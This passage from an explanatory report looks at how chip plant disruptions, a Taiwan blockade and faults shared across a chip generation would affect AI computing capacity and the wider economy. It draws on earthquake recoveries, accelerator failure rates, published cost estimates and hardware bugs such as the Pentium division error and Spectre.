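A factory with the higher defect rate could sell phone processors but would throw away nearly all of its large AI processors. In practice, makers save some of the faulty ones by switching off the damaged part, so real yields are higher than the formula gives. Engineers reduce *D* by tracing defects to their causes and changing the process. They may wait months to see whether a change has improved the finished chips, so a new production line can take a long time to reach a good yield.

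Customers must also approve the relocated production, which can slow a move even between plants owned by the same company, and even for older chips. TSMC's plant in Kumamoto makes image sensors, car chips and other products on mature nodes. An analyst at the research firm DIGITIMES, cited in 聯合新聞網's *熊本強震對台積電第3季營收影響有限 餘震成為機台復工最大變數* (2026), concluded that other plants might not be able to take over these products quickly, because the products need particular processes, quality checks and customer certification.

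Even a finished and approved design needs a factory with spare capacity, and TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines were full in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung's total foundry revenue was about 8 percent of TSMC's, so if revenue is a fair guide to output, doubling Samsung's production would replace less than a tenth of TSMC's. Most customers would therefore have to wait for new production lines, which need machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron. Moving to another plant that runs the same TSMC process avoids most of the redesign, which is one reason TSMC's plants outside Taiwan matter as a safeguard.

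### Four earthquakes

Earthquakes give partial evidence of how long a chip plant takes to recover. Magnitude measures the size of an earthquake, while intensity measures the shaking at a particular place. Taiwan and Japan both use intensity scales that go up to 7.

| Earthquake | Magnitude | Shaking at the plants | Return to production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 3 April 2024 | 7.2 | Foundries far from the epicentre | All TSMC plants within three days |
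| Taiwan, 21 January 2025 | 6.4 | Intensity 5 in the Southern Taiwan Science Park | TSMC's advanced Fab 18 within two days; date for its older Fab 14 still uncertain on 24 January |
| Taiwan, 27 December 2025 | 7.0 | Intensity 4 in Hsinchu, 2 to 3 in the south | TSMC close to full output within about two days, according to early reports |
| Kumamoto, 28 July 2026 | 7.1 | Intensity 5+ at TSMC's plant | Fully normal by 4 August |

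More than 70 percent of TSMC's machines were running again within ten hours of the April 2024 earthquake in Taiwan, as were more than 80 percent of those at its newest plants, according to Chen and Lin. The plants did not lose power, and the EUV machines were not damaged. TrendForce expected the effect on Nvidia's supply of AI chips to be manageable because TSMC made them in Tainan, far from the epicentre on the east coast (Taipei Times, 2024). TSMC expected to lose about NT$3 billion (US$92 million) after insurance, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024).

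The January 2025 earthquake was much weaker but cost TSMC more. TSMC (2025) estimated the loss at NT$5.3 billion after insurance, although it found no structural damage and kept its forecast for the year. Insurance may explain part of the difference, but location is the more likely explanation. The earthquake struck in Chiayi, only 9.4 kilometres below the surface, and shook the Southern Taiwan Science Park harder than TSMC's other sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers*. Forecasts of damage to the chip supply should therefore account for the expected shaking at each plant as well as the earthquake's magnitude.

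TSMC gave no number for the ruined wafers, and estimates varied widely. Tom's Hardware cited a report of up to 20,000 affected wafers in total. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expects Fab 18 Recovery by Jan. 23* (2025) cited newspaper reports of 25,000 to 30,000 damaged wafers at Fab 18 alone and more than 30,000 at Fab 14.

After an interruption, a chip factory could be running normally within days while a few customers still face a gap in deliveries much later, because ruined wafers have to be replaced. Engineers can repeat some steps, but at others, such as etching, they may have to scrap a whole batch, according to 自由財經's *強震後的反應 成就台積電霸業關鍵*. If a wafer is ruined three months into processing, its replacement needs another three months to reach the same point.

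The December 2025 earthquake began off the coast at a depth of 72.8 kilometres, according to Tom's Hardware. The shaking was too weak to be much of a test for the southern sites that hold most of TSMC's advanced capacity, though it was somewhat stronger at the company's 2-nanometre plant near Hsinchu.

The July 2026 earthquake in Kumamoto reached intensity 7 near the epicentre but only 5+ at TSMC's plant (Chen, 2026, *Magnitude 7.1 quake strikes Japan's Kumamoto*). TSMC began to resume operations that evening, according to Mint's *Japan's quake shakes Kumamoto, the city anchoring TSMC's ₹1.91 lakh crore expansion*. A full restart takes longer, the DIGITIMES analyst explained. Engineers first check the building, power and other utilities. They then inspect and recalibrate each machine and run test wafers through it to measure defects and film thickness. Only machines that pass return to production,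 usually starting with low-risk products. He warned that most machines might be back within hours but that full recovery could take days, weeks or even months. It took about a week, according to TSMC's statement in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026).

Tokyo Electron's recovery may have mattered more to the world's chip supply than TSMC's. Its two Kumamoto plants resumed full-scale operation on 3 August, six days after the earthquake (명, 2026, *다시 뛰기 시작하는 日구마모토… 반도체 정상화 속도*). Transport and parts deliveries were still disrupted, and some companies in the area did not expect normal output until mid-August.

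Some plants in Kumamoto took about a month to recover from earthquakes in 2016. Oyama says that factories restart faster after each earthquake because they improve their manuals and procedures. Better preparation may have helped when another earthquake struck in 2026, but 명, citing the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, gives another reason. The 2016 epicentre was close to the main chip plants, and the area suffered two shocks of intensity 7. In 2026 the epicentre was further away and no large aftershock followed.

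### Why Kumamoto is weak evidence about Taiwan

TSMC's Kumamoto plant makes chips on nodes from 12 to 28 nanometres. It was processing about 20,000 wafers a month, compared with a planned 55,000. The DIGITIMES analyst assumed an average price of $3,000 per wafer, which gives revenue of about $2 million a day, or $14 million for a lost week. TSMC's total revenue was around $500 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. Even if the plant had stayed closed for months, that total would hardly have changed, but a car maker waiting for one of the plant's chips could still have been in trouble.

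Spare capacity also lets a plant catch up. If a plant normally uses a fraction *u* of its capacity and stops for a time *T*, it loses *uT* of output. Once it restarts, it can make up the loss only with the unused fraction, 1 − *u*, so the time it needs is

catch-up time = *uT* / (1 − *u*).

If all of its planned capacity was ready, Kumamoto was running at 36 percent, and a plant at that level can make up a lost week of production in about four days. A plant running at 75 percent needs three weeks, one at 95 percent needs nineteen, and one that always runs at full capacity never catches up. Kumamoto was still adding capacity, so it probably had less spare capacity than the planned figure implies, but it was still much better placed to recover than a full 3-nanometre line.

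This also makes the earlier Taiwanese earthquakes a limited guide to the effects of a stop today. In January 2025, TrendForce estimated that mature production lines were running at 70 to 80 percent of capacity. It also thought that most new advanced wafers were going into customers' inventories, so a short interruption would do little harm. By mid-2026, TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines were full. Losing three days would now cut those lines' quarterly output by about 3 percent, with no idle machines to make it up.

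The four recoveries are still good evidence that moderate shaking doesn't cause a long stop when buildings, utilities and the most expensive machines survive. TSMC's newer plants also restarted faster than its older ones in both April 2024 and January 2025, which is encouraging because the newest plants tend to make the most advanced chips. But four events are weak evidence about rare disasters. Even if one in three earthquakes of this kind caused a long stop, there would be about a 20 percent chance of seeing four quick recoveries. The most violent shaking also missed the main advanced sites in all four earthquakes.

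Other causes could keep a plant closed for longer. TSMC warns in its annual report for 2024 that most of its plants, and many of its suppliers, are in areas prone to natural disasters and may face shortages of electricity or water. Power failures have interrupted its production before. In a long blackout or a blockade, engineers might have undamaged machines but no electricity or chemicals to run them, and the restart procedures that worked after the earthquakes would help little until supplies returned.

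## What happens if new chips stop arriving

If every foundry in Taiwan stopped tomorrow, the AI services that banks and freight firms use would still work the next morning, because they run on accelerators already installed in data centres. The harm to them would build over months. Car and phone factories would be in trouble much sooner, because they use up chips every day.

### How fast AI capacity would run short

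Suppose that 9 percent of accelerators fail each year and nobody can repair or replace them. Suppose also that the machines exactly met demand on the day supplies stopped, and that demand was going to double within a year. After that year, 91 of every 100 accelerators still work, but users want the work of 200, so the machines cover only about 46 percent of what users need. More generally, if a fraction *f* of accelerators fails each year and demand multiplies by *g* each year, the share of demand covered after *t* years is

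((1 − *f*) / *g*)ᵗ.

With the same assumptions, the machines would cover 82 percent of demand after three months and 67 percent after six.

Most of this gap comes from growth in demand. Coverage would fall to 50 percent even if no accelerator failed, compared with 46 percent with failures. Total capacity is only 9 percent lower than on the first day, so existing customers could keep most of their service if they had priority. The shortage would then mainly affect work not yet handed to AI. Firms that had already cut staff because they expected more capacity would be worse off.

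*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 148 interruptions from faulty accelerators and 72 from faulty accelerator memory during 54 days of training a large Meta model on about 16,000 Nvidia H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* converted these faults into a yearly rate of about 9 percent.

Interruptions can outnumber permanent accelerator failures, because some machines work again after a reset or repair, and one bad machine can interrupt training many times. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which uses newer data from Meta, traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. It reported 2.3 interruptions of all kinds per 1,000 servers a day, about 30 percent of them from faulty accelerator memory or processors. If each server holds eight accelerators, a common design,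 those faults cause about three interruptions a year per 100 accelerators.

Permanent losses may be lower still. In the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019, more than 95 percent of the accelerators in the best-cooled section lasted three years, a loss of less than 2 percent a year (Goedecke, *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*). Newer accelerators draw more power and may wear out faster. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites much higher hardware failure rates at IBM, of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. Even 2 percent a month would remove 22 percent of capacity in a year if no failed machines were repaired. Repairs could stop in a long stoppage because vendors need spare parts too.

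This table shows the share of demand that the remaining machines could cover after one year:

| Accelerators lost in the year | Demand stays level | Demand doubles | Demand triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 49% | 33% |
| 9% | 91% | 46% | 30% |
| 22% | 78% | 39% | 26% |

Doubling may be too low a forecast. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If so, at least two-thirds of the capacity in place at the end of that year was less than a year old. These figures measure how much hardware companies installed, not how much customers needed. But Epoch AI found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that demand for the text that AI models process and produce appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. The installed machines may therefore already fall short of demand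 on the day new chips stop arriving.

Model providers could soften the shortage by moving machines from training new models to answering customers. In a hypothetical example, a provider uses 60 of its 100 accelerators to answer customers and 40 for training. Nine machines then fail, and customer demand doubles, so the provider needs 120 accelerators to answer customers. If it stops training and uses all 91 remaining machines to answer customers, it can meet 76 percent of demand. It would develop no new models in the meantime, and some of the training machines might not suit the new work.

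Data centres would also keep old accelerators for longer. In an analysis reported by Fortune (2026), an H100 made $36,000 in profit in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. Old machines become unprofitable largely because newer ones do more work with the same electricity, so owners would have less reason to retire working machines if no newer ones arrived.

### Who runs out first

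How soon a factory stops depends on its stock of the scarcest part. Bloomberg Economics (2026) expects that a blockade of Taiwan would exhaust chip inventories within weeks. Mickle reports in a New York Times investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, that a confidential 2022 McKinsey study found many of the biggest US technology companies could operate for several months. Both estimates could be right, because large companies can afford bigger stocks than most of their suppliers and smaller rivals.

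A manufacturer that needs many different chips is especially exposed. The historian Chris Miller, in a conversation published by the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that a car missing one chip is still unfinished. Modern cars contain 1,000 to 3,000 chips, according to ITIF's *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth*. Suppose a car uses 500 different kinds, and each has a 99.9 percent chance of being in stock on a given day, independently of the others. The chance that all 500 are in stock is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent.

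The car-chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 began when car makers cancelled chip orders as the pandemic closed factories and showrooms. Chip makers sold that capacity to companies making computers and other electronics, so when car sales recovered sooner than expected, car makers had to wait for new production. A fire at a Japanese plant owned by Renesas, a major supplier of car chips, made the shortage worse in 2021. In September of that year, the consulting firm AlixPartners forecast that car makers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles and lose $210 billion in revenue in 2021. That is about $27,000 per vehicle, while the missing chip might cost a few dollars. The loss to the whole economy differed from the car makers' lost revenue, partly because buyers postponed some purchases and paid more for the cars they could get.

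A political dispute caused a similar problem in 2025. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple, cheap chips such as diodes and transistors. It produces many of its wafers in Europe but packages most of its chips in China. The Dutch government took powers over the company at the end of September, and China responded in early October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. By the end of the month, Honda had stopped production at a car plant in Mexico. China later allowed some exports to resume, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. Europe's wafer factories were little help to car makers during the dispute because the wafers still needed packaging.

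AI companies have the same weakness on a larger scale. TSMC has begun making Nvidia's AI chips in Arizona, but in October 2025 it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging, according to Mickle. A blockade of Taiwan would have stopped deliveries of finished chips from Arizona too, unless another plant could package them.

Memory makers kept producing during the memory shortage of 2026, but demand from AI data centres grew faster than supply. Prices for RAM, the working memory in computers, rose 90 percent in the first quarter, according to ITIF. Companies building AI data centres could pay these prices more easily than the makers of cheap phones and laptops, whose margins are thin. In a wider chip shortage, AI companies might also outbid other buyers for the advanced chips still being made. Their growth would then slow later than that of other buyers, but their purchases would make the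 shortage worse for everyone else.

Buyers could not get enough chips by paying more if most advanced production had stopped. Bloomberg Intelligence, a separate group whose industry estimates appear in the Bloomberg Economics report, expects a war over Taiwan to cut smartphone sales by as much as 80 percent once shops and distributors sold out. Apple could lose more than 90 percent of its iPhone sales, while Samsung would do better because it makes about a third of its phone processors itself. PC makers would lose 30 to 40 percent of their revenue, with Intel's factories filling part of the gap. Car makers get about 18 percent of their chips from Taiwan, and many of those chips are easier to replace because they are made on older nodes. Even so, the car-chip shortage suggests that losing a few irreplaceable chips could stop far more than 18 percent of car production.

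### What a blockade or war could cost

Published estimates of the damage differ widely, partly because they describe different events. Bloomberg Economics models both a blockade and a war between the United States and China. McKinsey, in a study commissioned by the Semiconductor Industry Association, examined what would happen if companies could no longer get chips from Taiwan. The Institute for Economics and Peace also publishes estimates on its website, Vision of Humanity.

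| Estimate | Loss of output in the first year | Substitution | Duration | Sanctions and trade | Part caused by chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, blockade | World 5.3%; US 3.2%; China 8.9% | None: output falls in line with chip supply | One year | 50% tariffs between the US and China; 25% between US allies and China | The largest part, but no exact figure |
| Bloomberg Economics, war | World 9.6% ($10.6 trillion); US 6.6%; China 11% | None: output falls in line with chip supply | One year | No US–China trade; 50% tariffs between US allies and China; disrupted ports | No separate figure |
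| Institute for Economics and Peace, blockade | World 2.8% ($2.7 trillion); China 7% | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| McKinsey, loss of Taiwan's chips | US 11%; China 16% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Apparently all of it |

Bloomberg Economics explains its method most clearly. Under a blockade, it assumes that output of advanced electronics falls by 60 percent and output in other chip-using industries by 30 percent. In a war, it assumes falls of 75 and 65 percent outside China, because China also stops exporting chips and the fighting disrupts other supplies. It then estimates how the losses spread, for example from car factories to the steel makers that supply them. It also adds a financial shock and, in the war scenario, damage to shipping.

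By a rough calculation, factories that lack chips directly account for 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points of the blockade's total loss of 5.3 percent of world output. Industries that buy chips as a direct input happen to produce 5.3 percent of world output too, and the calculation assumes that their output falls by 30 to 60 percent. The other 2.1 to 3.7 points must come from trade, financial markets and the suppliers of those industries. Some of that is still an indirect effect of the chip shortage, so the shortage is responsible for more of the total than the direct loss alone.

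Two assumptions probably make the blockade estimate too high. First, Bloomberg Economics assumes no substitution for a whole year, although customers would start changing designs and suppliers as soon as they could. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) points out that switching chips can require lengthy software changes and certification, so zero substitution is more believable in the first months than in the last. Second, Bloomberg Economics assumes for simplicity that the blockade lasts a year, but expects a real one to end much sooner. If losses were spread evenly, a three-month blockade would cost about 1.3 percent of a year's world output. Chip stockpiles could reduce that figure, but a slow restart could raise it, because idled foundries might need months to resume exports.

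Other assumptions could make the estimate too low. Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan at 62 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors, based on 2024 data. The often-quoted figure of over 90 percent is based on a different measure. But if Taiwan's true share of advanced capacity were 90 percent, a blockade would remove nearly 1.5 times as much of the advanced supply. Bloomberg Economics also warns that AI investment could fall further in a crisis than it does in its model.

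These estimates mostly leave out the effects of a gradual loss of AI capacity. The industries that Bloomberg Economics treats as direct chip users are all manufacturers, such as makers of electronics, machinery and vehicles, so a bank that cannot expand its AI service isn't included. This may help explain why the estimated cost of a war barely changed between editions, despite the rapid growth of AI. The earlier estimate was $10 trillion, about 10 percent of world output, according to Taiwan News.

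The institute's estimate for a blockade, 2.8 percent, is about half of Bloomberg's, but their estimates for China are much closer, at 7 and 8.9 percent. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about the rest of the world. They also disagree sharply about Taiwan, whose economy shrinks by nearly 40 percent in the institute's scenario and by 12.5 percent in Bloomberg's. Because the institute's article doesn't explain its method, readers can't tell whether the institute assumes more substitution, a shorter blockade or milder sanctions. Its lower estimate is useful for showing that forecasts differ, but it's weak evidence that a blockade would be less harmful than Bloomberg expects.

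McKinsey's estimate that a loss of chips would cut US output by 11 percent is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Bloomberg Economics expects a loss of 6.6 percent from a war that also ends trade with China. A longer stoppage or greater damage to industries that use chips indirectly could explain the difference, but the New York Times report doesn't give McKinsey's assumptions. The chip industry had an interest in a high figure because it was seeking government subsidies in 2022. But the association kept the study confidential, which suggests it didn't want the number mainly for publicity.

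Some of this uncertainty would remain even with better models. Rhodium Group, a research firm quoted in Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?*, noted that crucial data on chip supply chains isn't public and that ripple effects are very hard to estimate.

### Does dependence deter war?

Some people argue that the economic damage from a war makes one less likely. In a 2021 article, Taiwan's former president Tsai Ing-wen called the chip industry a "silicon shield" (Klingler-Vidra, 2026, *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*). She argued that an invasion would do so much economic damage that Taiwan's allies would have to come to its defence. The damage could also deter China directly, since both Bloomberg Economics and McKinsey expect China to lose a larger share of its output than the United States. When US officials warned chip executives in 2021 about an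 invasion, some doubted that China would harm its own economy this way.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine a few months later weakened that argument. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told executives it showed that countries would seize territory even at the expense of their economies. But the prospect of economic losses may still deter some wars, and nobody can count the invasions that governments decided against for that reason. China also depends more on foreign chips and trade with rich countries than Russia did, though its leaders may value control of Taiwan more than either.

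Taiwan's importance could also make it a more attractive target. The Institute for Economics and Peace suggests that China might want control of the island's chip industry for its own long-term security. Capturing the foundries would probably not be enough to keep them running, because they need foreign machines, software, materials and engineers. Mark Liu warned when he was TSMC's chairman that an invasion would leave the company's factories "not operable", according to IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain*.

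Even if China could not take the factories and use them, it might gain by denying them to others. Lawfare describes AI as a strategic priority for China and says that leading Chinese laboratories lag US competitors by only a few months. If Chinese leaders believed that the AI race would decide which country was more powerful, they might accept heavy losses to stop US companies from getting new accelerators. They would need to think that this would set the United States back more than China in the race, even if China lost more output. A blockade would slow American AI development without ending it, because existing US data centres would keep running.

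The silicon shield also does little to prevent accidents or limited pressure. Ships could collide during a military exercise and start a conflict that neither government planned. China could also inspect ships travelling to Taiwan but let chips leave, which would put pressure on Taiwan without causing the global losses that are supposed to bring its allies to its defence. Bloomberg Economics considers the most likely of its five scenarios to be one in which tensions rise without a major crisis, and estimates that this would cost only 0.2 percent of world output in the first year.

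Efforts to reduce dependence on Taiwan could weaken whatever deterrence exists. If the United States made most of its own advanced chips, a war would harm it less, but it would also have one less reason to defend the island. Even with planned spending of $200 billion on US chip plants, however, the country would have only about 10 percent of the world's chip production in 2030, according to industry figures cited by Mickle. China is also trying to become less dependent. In March 2026, 13 Chinese chip executives proposed raising the country's self-sufficiency in chips from about 33 percent to 80 percent by 2030, though their plans for fully domestic equipment cover only the 7- and 14-nanometre generations. If China came close to that target while the rest of the world still relied on Taiwan, a blockade would do less harm to China but almost as much harm to other countries as it would now.

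## Faults shared by a whole generation of chips

A fault in installed chips could give customers much less warning than a halt in new supply, because every chip of the same generation may have it. No such fault has yet stopped an economy, but past cases show how one can reach millions of machines and why some repairs take years.

### How one mistake reaches millions of chips

A foundry prints every copy of a chip from the same set of masks, so a design mistake ends up in every copy. A manufacturing fault may affect only the chips from one plant or one period. Chips also need firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, and accelerators need a driver, which the operating system uses to give them work. A mistake in either can reach chips that have worked well for years when their owners install an update.

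| Where the mistake is | Which chips it reaches | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Design | All chips made from the same masks | New masks for future chips; for existing ones, a software workaround if possible, otherwise replacement |
| Manufacturing | Chips from the affected plant or period | Usually replacement |
| Firmware | All chips running that version | An update, plus replacement of any chips the firmware has damaged |
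| Driver | All machines running that version | An update or a return to the earlier version |

Design mistakes are easiest to fix before the chips reach customers. In 2024, Nvidia found a flaw in its Blackwell accelerators that reduced the share of chips that worked. It corrected the problem by changing a mask before shipping in volume, so customers had no faulty machines to repair. Factory tests are good at finding chips that don't work, but they can easily miss a chip that produces one wrong result in several billion.

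### The Pentium division error

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, did division one digit at a time, as in long division, and looked up each digit in a built-in table of 2,048 entries. If a digit was slightly wrong, the next one could correct it. But five entries that should have contained a 2 contained a 0, and later digits could not correct an error that large.

Intel blamed a script that had left out the five entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the table from a microscope examination of the chip, counts 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. It attributes them instead to a mathematical mistake about where one boundary in the table should run.

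Only about one in 9 billion random divisions gives a wrong answer, and the error is usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit. Intel's own testers found the problem in May 1994, about a year after the Pentium's release, and the company quietly corrected the design. That October, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that three Pentium computers gave the wrong answer for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441, while his older computers gave the right one.

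Intel estimated that a typical user would meet a division error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold Pentium computers but also had a competing processor, said spreadsheet users could meet one as often as every 24 days, according to Hill (1995), in *Computers*. Most analysts thought IBM had overestimated the error rate. But Intel's figure implies that a typical user's computer does only about 900 divisions a day. A computer doing a billion random divisions a second would produce an error every nine seconds, so a fault that hardly matters on a home computer could be a constant problem in a data centre.

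Intel could not repair the chips with an update, because their microcode (the firmware inside a processor) was in permanent memory. In December 1994, it agreed to replace any flawed Pentium on request. Intel put the cost at $475 million before tax in its 1994 annual report, including replacements and written-off stock. About half of that was for 1.5 million unsold chips, according to Hill. An estimated 5.5 million computers with flawed chips were already in use, but their owners returned fewer than 10 percent of the chips. Large companies returned about a quarter of theirs, while consumers returned at most 3 percent.

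Intel's next processor, the Pentium Pro, had microcode that the company could partly change after sale. Engineers had added this feature for testing, but after the division error, Intel realised that the feature could also be used to repair faults.

### Spectre and Meltdown

To save time, modern processors predict which instructions a program will need next and start work on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces of the work remain in its cache, a small store of fast memory. Researchers announced in January 2018 that attackers could use these traces to read private data. They called the weaknesses Spectre and Meltdown.

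The techniques had gone unreported for years. They affected most modern processors, so far more machines were vulnerable than in the Pentium case. By mid-January 2018, Intel had released firmware updates for 90 percent of the processors it had introduced in the previous five years, according to SecurityWeek's *Intel Tests Performance Impact of CPU Patches on Data Centers*.

Software companies could block Meltdown by keeping the operating system's memory separate from that of ordinary programs. Defending against Spectre required new microcode, changes to the operating system and new versions of some programs. Randal (2023) concludes in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* that engineers have managed to control Meltdown-type flaws, but that the usual combination of fixes protects against only a small subset of the known variants. Each new layer of protection can slow the processor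 further.

Measured slowdowns varied by task. In Intel's own data centre tests, reported by SecurityWeek, typical business tasks slowed by 0 to 2 percent, transaction processing by about 4 percent and one storage test by 25 percent. *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2018) reports tests on a supercomputer at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. With all the fixes applied to a standard operating system, opening network connections was 15 to 21 percent slower, and writing to disk one byte at a time was 33 to 50 percent slower. The researchers chose those tasks to show the worst case, but training a small neural network also became 16 percent slower. Most of that slowdown came from the microcode and remained when they turned off the other protections.

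The fixes themselves caused failures. Some computers restarted more often after Intel's firmware update, and Microsoft's first patches stopped some machines with AMD processors from starting. An urgent update sent to every machine at once can therefore make many of them fail together, even if the flaw it repairs has never caused an outage.

### How a security fix can use up spare capacity

Slowing a processor does little harm if it has spare capacity. In one of the Intel tests that SecurityWeek reported, throughput fell by 18 percent when the processor was busy but didn't fall when it was lightly used.

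Suppose a data centre can handle 100 requests a second and receives 95. A security fix then reduces its speed by 10 percent, so it can handle only 90. It now serves 90 of every 95 requests, or about 95 percent of its load. In general, if *u* is the fraction of capacity in use before the fix and *s* is the fraction of speed lost, then

share of load served = min(1, (1 − *s*) / *u*).

| Capacity in use before the fix | Load served after losing 2% of speed | After losing 10% | After losing 20% |
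|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| 95% | 100% | 95% | 84% |

If the data centre in the example queues unanswered requests, the queue grows by five every second and reaches 18,000 after an hour. Long before then, some customers would probably give up or resend their requests, which would add to the load. The owner could refuse less urgent work, delay the fix and accept the security risk, or buy about 6 percent more machines. But new machines might not be available in a chip shortage, and rivals with the same chips would have lost capacity to the same fix.

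### Damage that an update cannot undo

Intel's 13th and 14th generation desktop processors became unstable because high voltage and heat aged a circuit that distributes the clock signal, which synchronizes the processor's parts. As the signal drifted, programs and whole computers began to crash. Hannaford's *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update* lists four causes. Some motherboards supplied more power than Intel recommended, and mistakes in the microcode or motherboard firmware allowed too much voltage or heat in three situations.

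The problem took a long time to find because it developed gradually. The first signs appeared in late 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *After a year, Firefox finally stops crashing on Intel's Raptor Lake CPUs*, and Intel did not confirm all four causes until September 2024. Its microcode updates that year reduced the voltage and barely slowed the chips in Intel's tests. Intel later released another update after some computers became unstable while running light workloads for several days.

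None of these updates repairs a damaged chip, so the only complete fix is to replace it. Intel extended its warranty by two years, to a maximum of five, but did not recall the processors or stop selling them, according to PC Gamer's *Intel has no plans to recall those crashing 13th and 14th gen*. Without a recall, the total cost is hard to estimate because it depends on how many owners claim a replacement and how much time they lose to crashes.

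As of August 2024, Intel had not announced how many chips were affected. Some game studios and online gaming companies reported that half or more of their chips had failed. Puget Systems (2024), which builds workstations, saw only five to seven failures a month among its customers, all after at least six months of use. It credits its cautious power settings for the low number. Differences in workload may also explain part of the gap, and companies with many failures had more reason to report them.

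Some of these processors also had a separate manufacturing fault that made diagnosis harder: oxidation damaged the metal connections between layers. Intel found the fault in 2022, improved its production and testing in early 2023, and removed affected chips from its supply chain by early 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel announces an extra two years of warranty for its chips*. The symptoms resembled those of voltage damage, and Intel told customers there was no practical way to tell the two apart on a computer in use. An owner could therefore install the right microcode update and still have a failing chip.

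### Wrong answers that nobody notices

Unlike a crash, silent data corruption gives the user no warning that something is wrong. Engineers at Google and Meta have found processors in their data centres that pass ordinary tests but make mistakes in certain calculations. The cause may be a tiny defect in one chip, and the mistakes may appear only at some temperatures or with some numbers. Some of Intel's early 386 processors had a related problem and unpredictably got multiplications wrong under particular combinations of temperature, voltage and speed.

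A wrong answer is easy to miss when it looks reasonable. Computers often store a number as 32 binary digits, or bits, and changing one bit of 0.5 can have very different effects:

- changing the last bit gives about 0.50000006, which would rarely matter;
- changing one of the bits that set the number's scale gives 1, so an even chance becomes a certainty;
- changing another of those bits gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would probably cause an obvious failure.

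A bank's software might reject the huge number automatically, but it could accept a probability of 1 as an ordinary result.

A fault in Intel's 13th and 14th generation processors affected Firefox. Some processor cores occasionally read incorrect or outdated data, according to Tom's Hardware. The wrong value sent Firefox to a position outside a list, so the browser crashed and Mozilla received a report. If the value had pointed to a different position inside the list, Firefox might have continued with the wrong data. After more than a year of investigation, Mozilla changed its own software to avoid the problem.

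Even a very low rate of defective chips matters for large AI jobs. If a fraction *d* of accelerators is defective and a job uses *n* of them, the chance that it includes at least one defective accelerator is

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

Suppose, for illustration, that one accelerator in 10,000 is defective. A job that uses eight accelerators has less than a 0.1 percent chance of including a defective one, but a training run that uses 16,000 has an 80 percent chance. During training, accelerators combine their results after each step, so an error from one can affect the whole model.

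Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers at Meta, which suggests that a few machines can cause most of the trouble. An operator can remove those machines. But these errors were large enough to stop the training run, and smaller ones could have gone unnoticed, so a count of interruptions is a poor measure of silent corruption.

The most direct check is to repeat a calculation on another chip and compare the answers. Repeating every calculation would roughly double the computing required, while repeating a random 1 percent would, on average, miss about 100 wrong answers before catching one. Comparing two chips would usually reveal a random defect in one of them, but three Pentiums gave the same wrong answer to Nicely's division because they shared a design. He needed an older kind of processor to show that they were wrong.

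Attackers may also be able to cause errors. Researchers have shown that a malicious program can change data in some GPUs' memory, and that customers who share a GPU can sometimes learn about each other's work. Error-correcting memory makes altered data less likely, and giving each customer a separate GPU makes spying less likely. Both protections can reduce the capacity available for useful work.

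### Would one dominant vendor change the outcome?

Past flaws did limited damage even when one company supplied most of the chips. In 1994, 80 percent of the world's personal computers had Intel processors, according to Time's *When the Chips Are Down*. But only the newest of those processors had the division error, and it rarely changed an answer enough to matter. Spectre and Meltdown affected far more machines, but attackers needed skill to exploit them, and engineers could release fixes in stages. The unstable Intel processors failed at different times, so owners could replace them gradually.

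Those reasons are less reassuring for accelerators. Nvidia is the largest seller, and AI companies have bought much of their capacity recently. If the world's stock of AI computing power kept tripling every year, as Epoch AI estimated it did in 2025, about eight-ninths of it would be less than two years old. A fault that took two years to find, as the Intel instability did, could be in most of the machines by then.

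The share of capacity that a fault stops is roughly

vendor's share × faulty generation's share of that vendor's machines × share of those machines that fail at the same time.

Suppose one vendor supplies 80 percent of the world's AI capacity, and 60 percent of its machines use the same faulty generation of chips. If 5 percent of those machines fail at once, the world loses 2.4 percent of its capacity. If a bad firmware update stops all of them, the loss is 48 percent. The vendor's share is the same in both cases, so the size of the loss depends mostly on how many of the machines fail together.

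AI companies can also respond faster than the Pentium's owners did. A few large operators run many of the accelerators and employ engineers who can test an update on 1 percent of the machines before installing it on the rest. Such testing works well against an update that causes crashes within hours, but it would not have caught the damage Puget Systems saw, which appeared only after six months.

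Replacing the chips would take much longer than correcting the software. If a year's production equals two-thirds of the installed stock, as Epoch AI's estimate implies, replacing 48 percent of the stock would take almost nine months. During that time, the factories could make no accelerators for anyone else.

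## Outages and withdrawals at model providers

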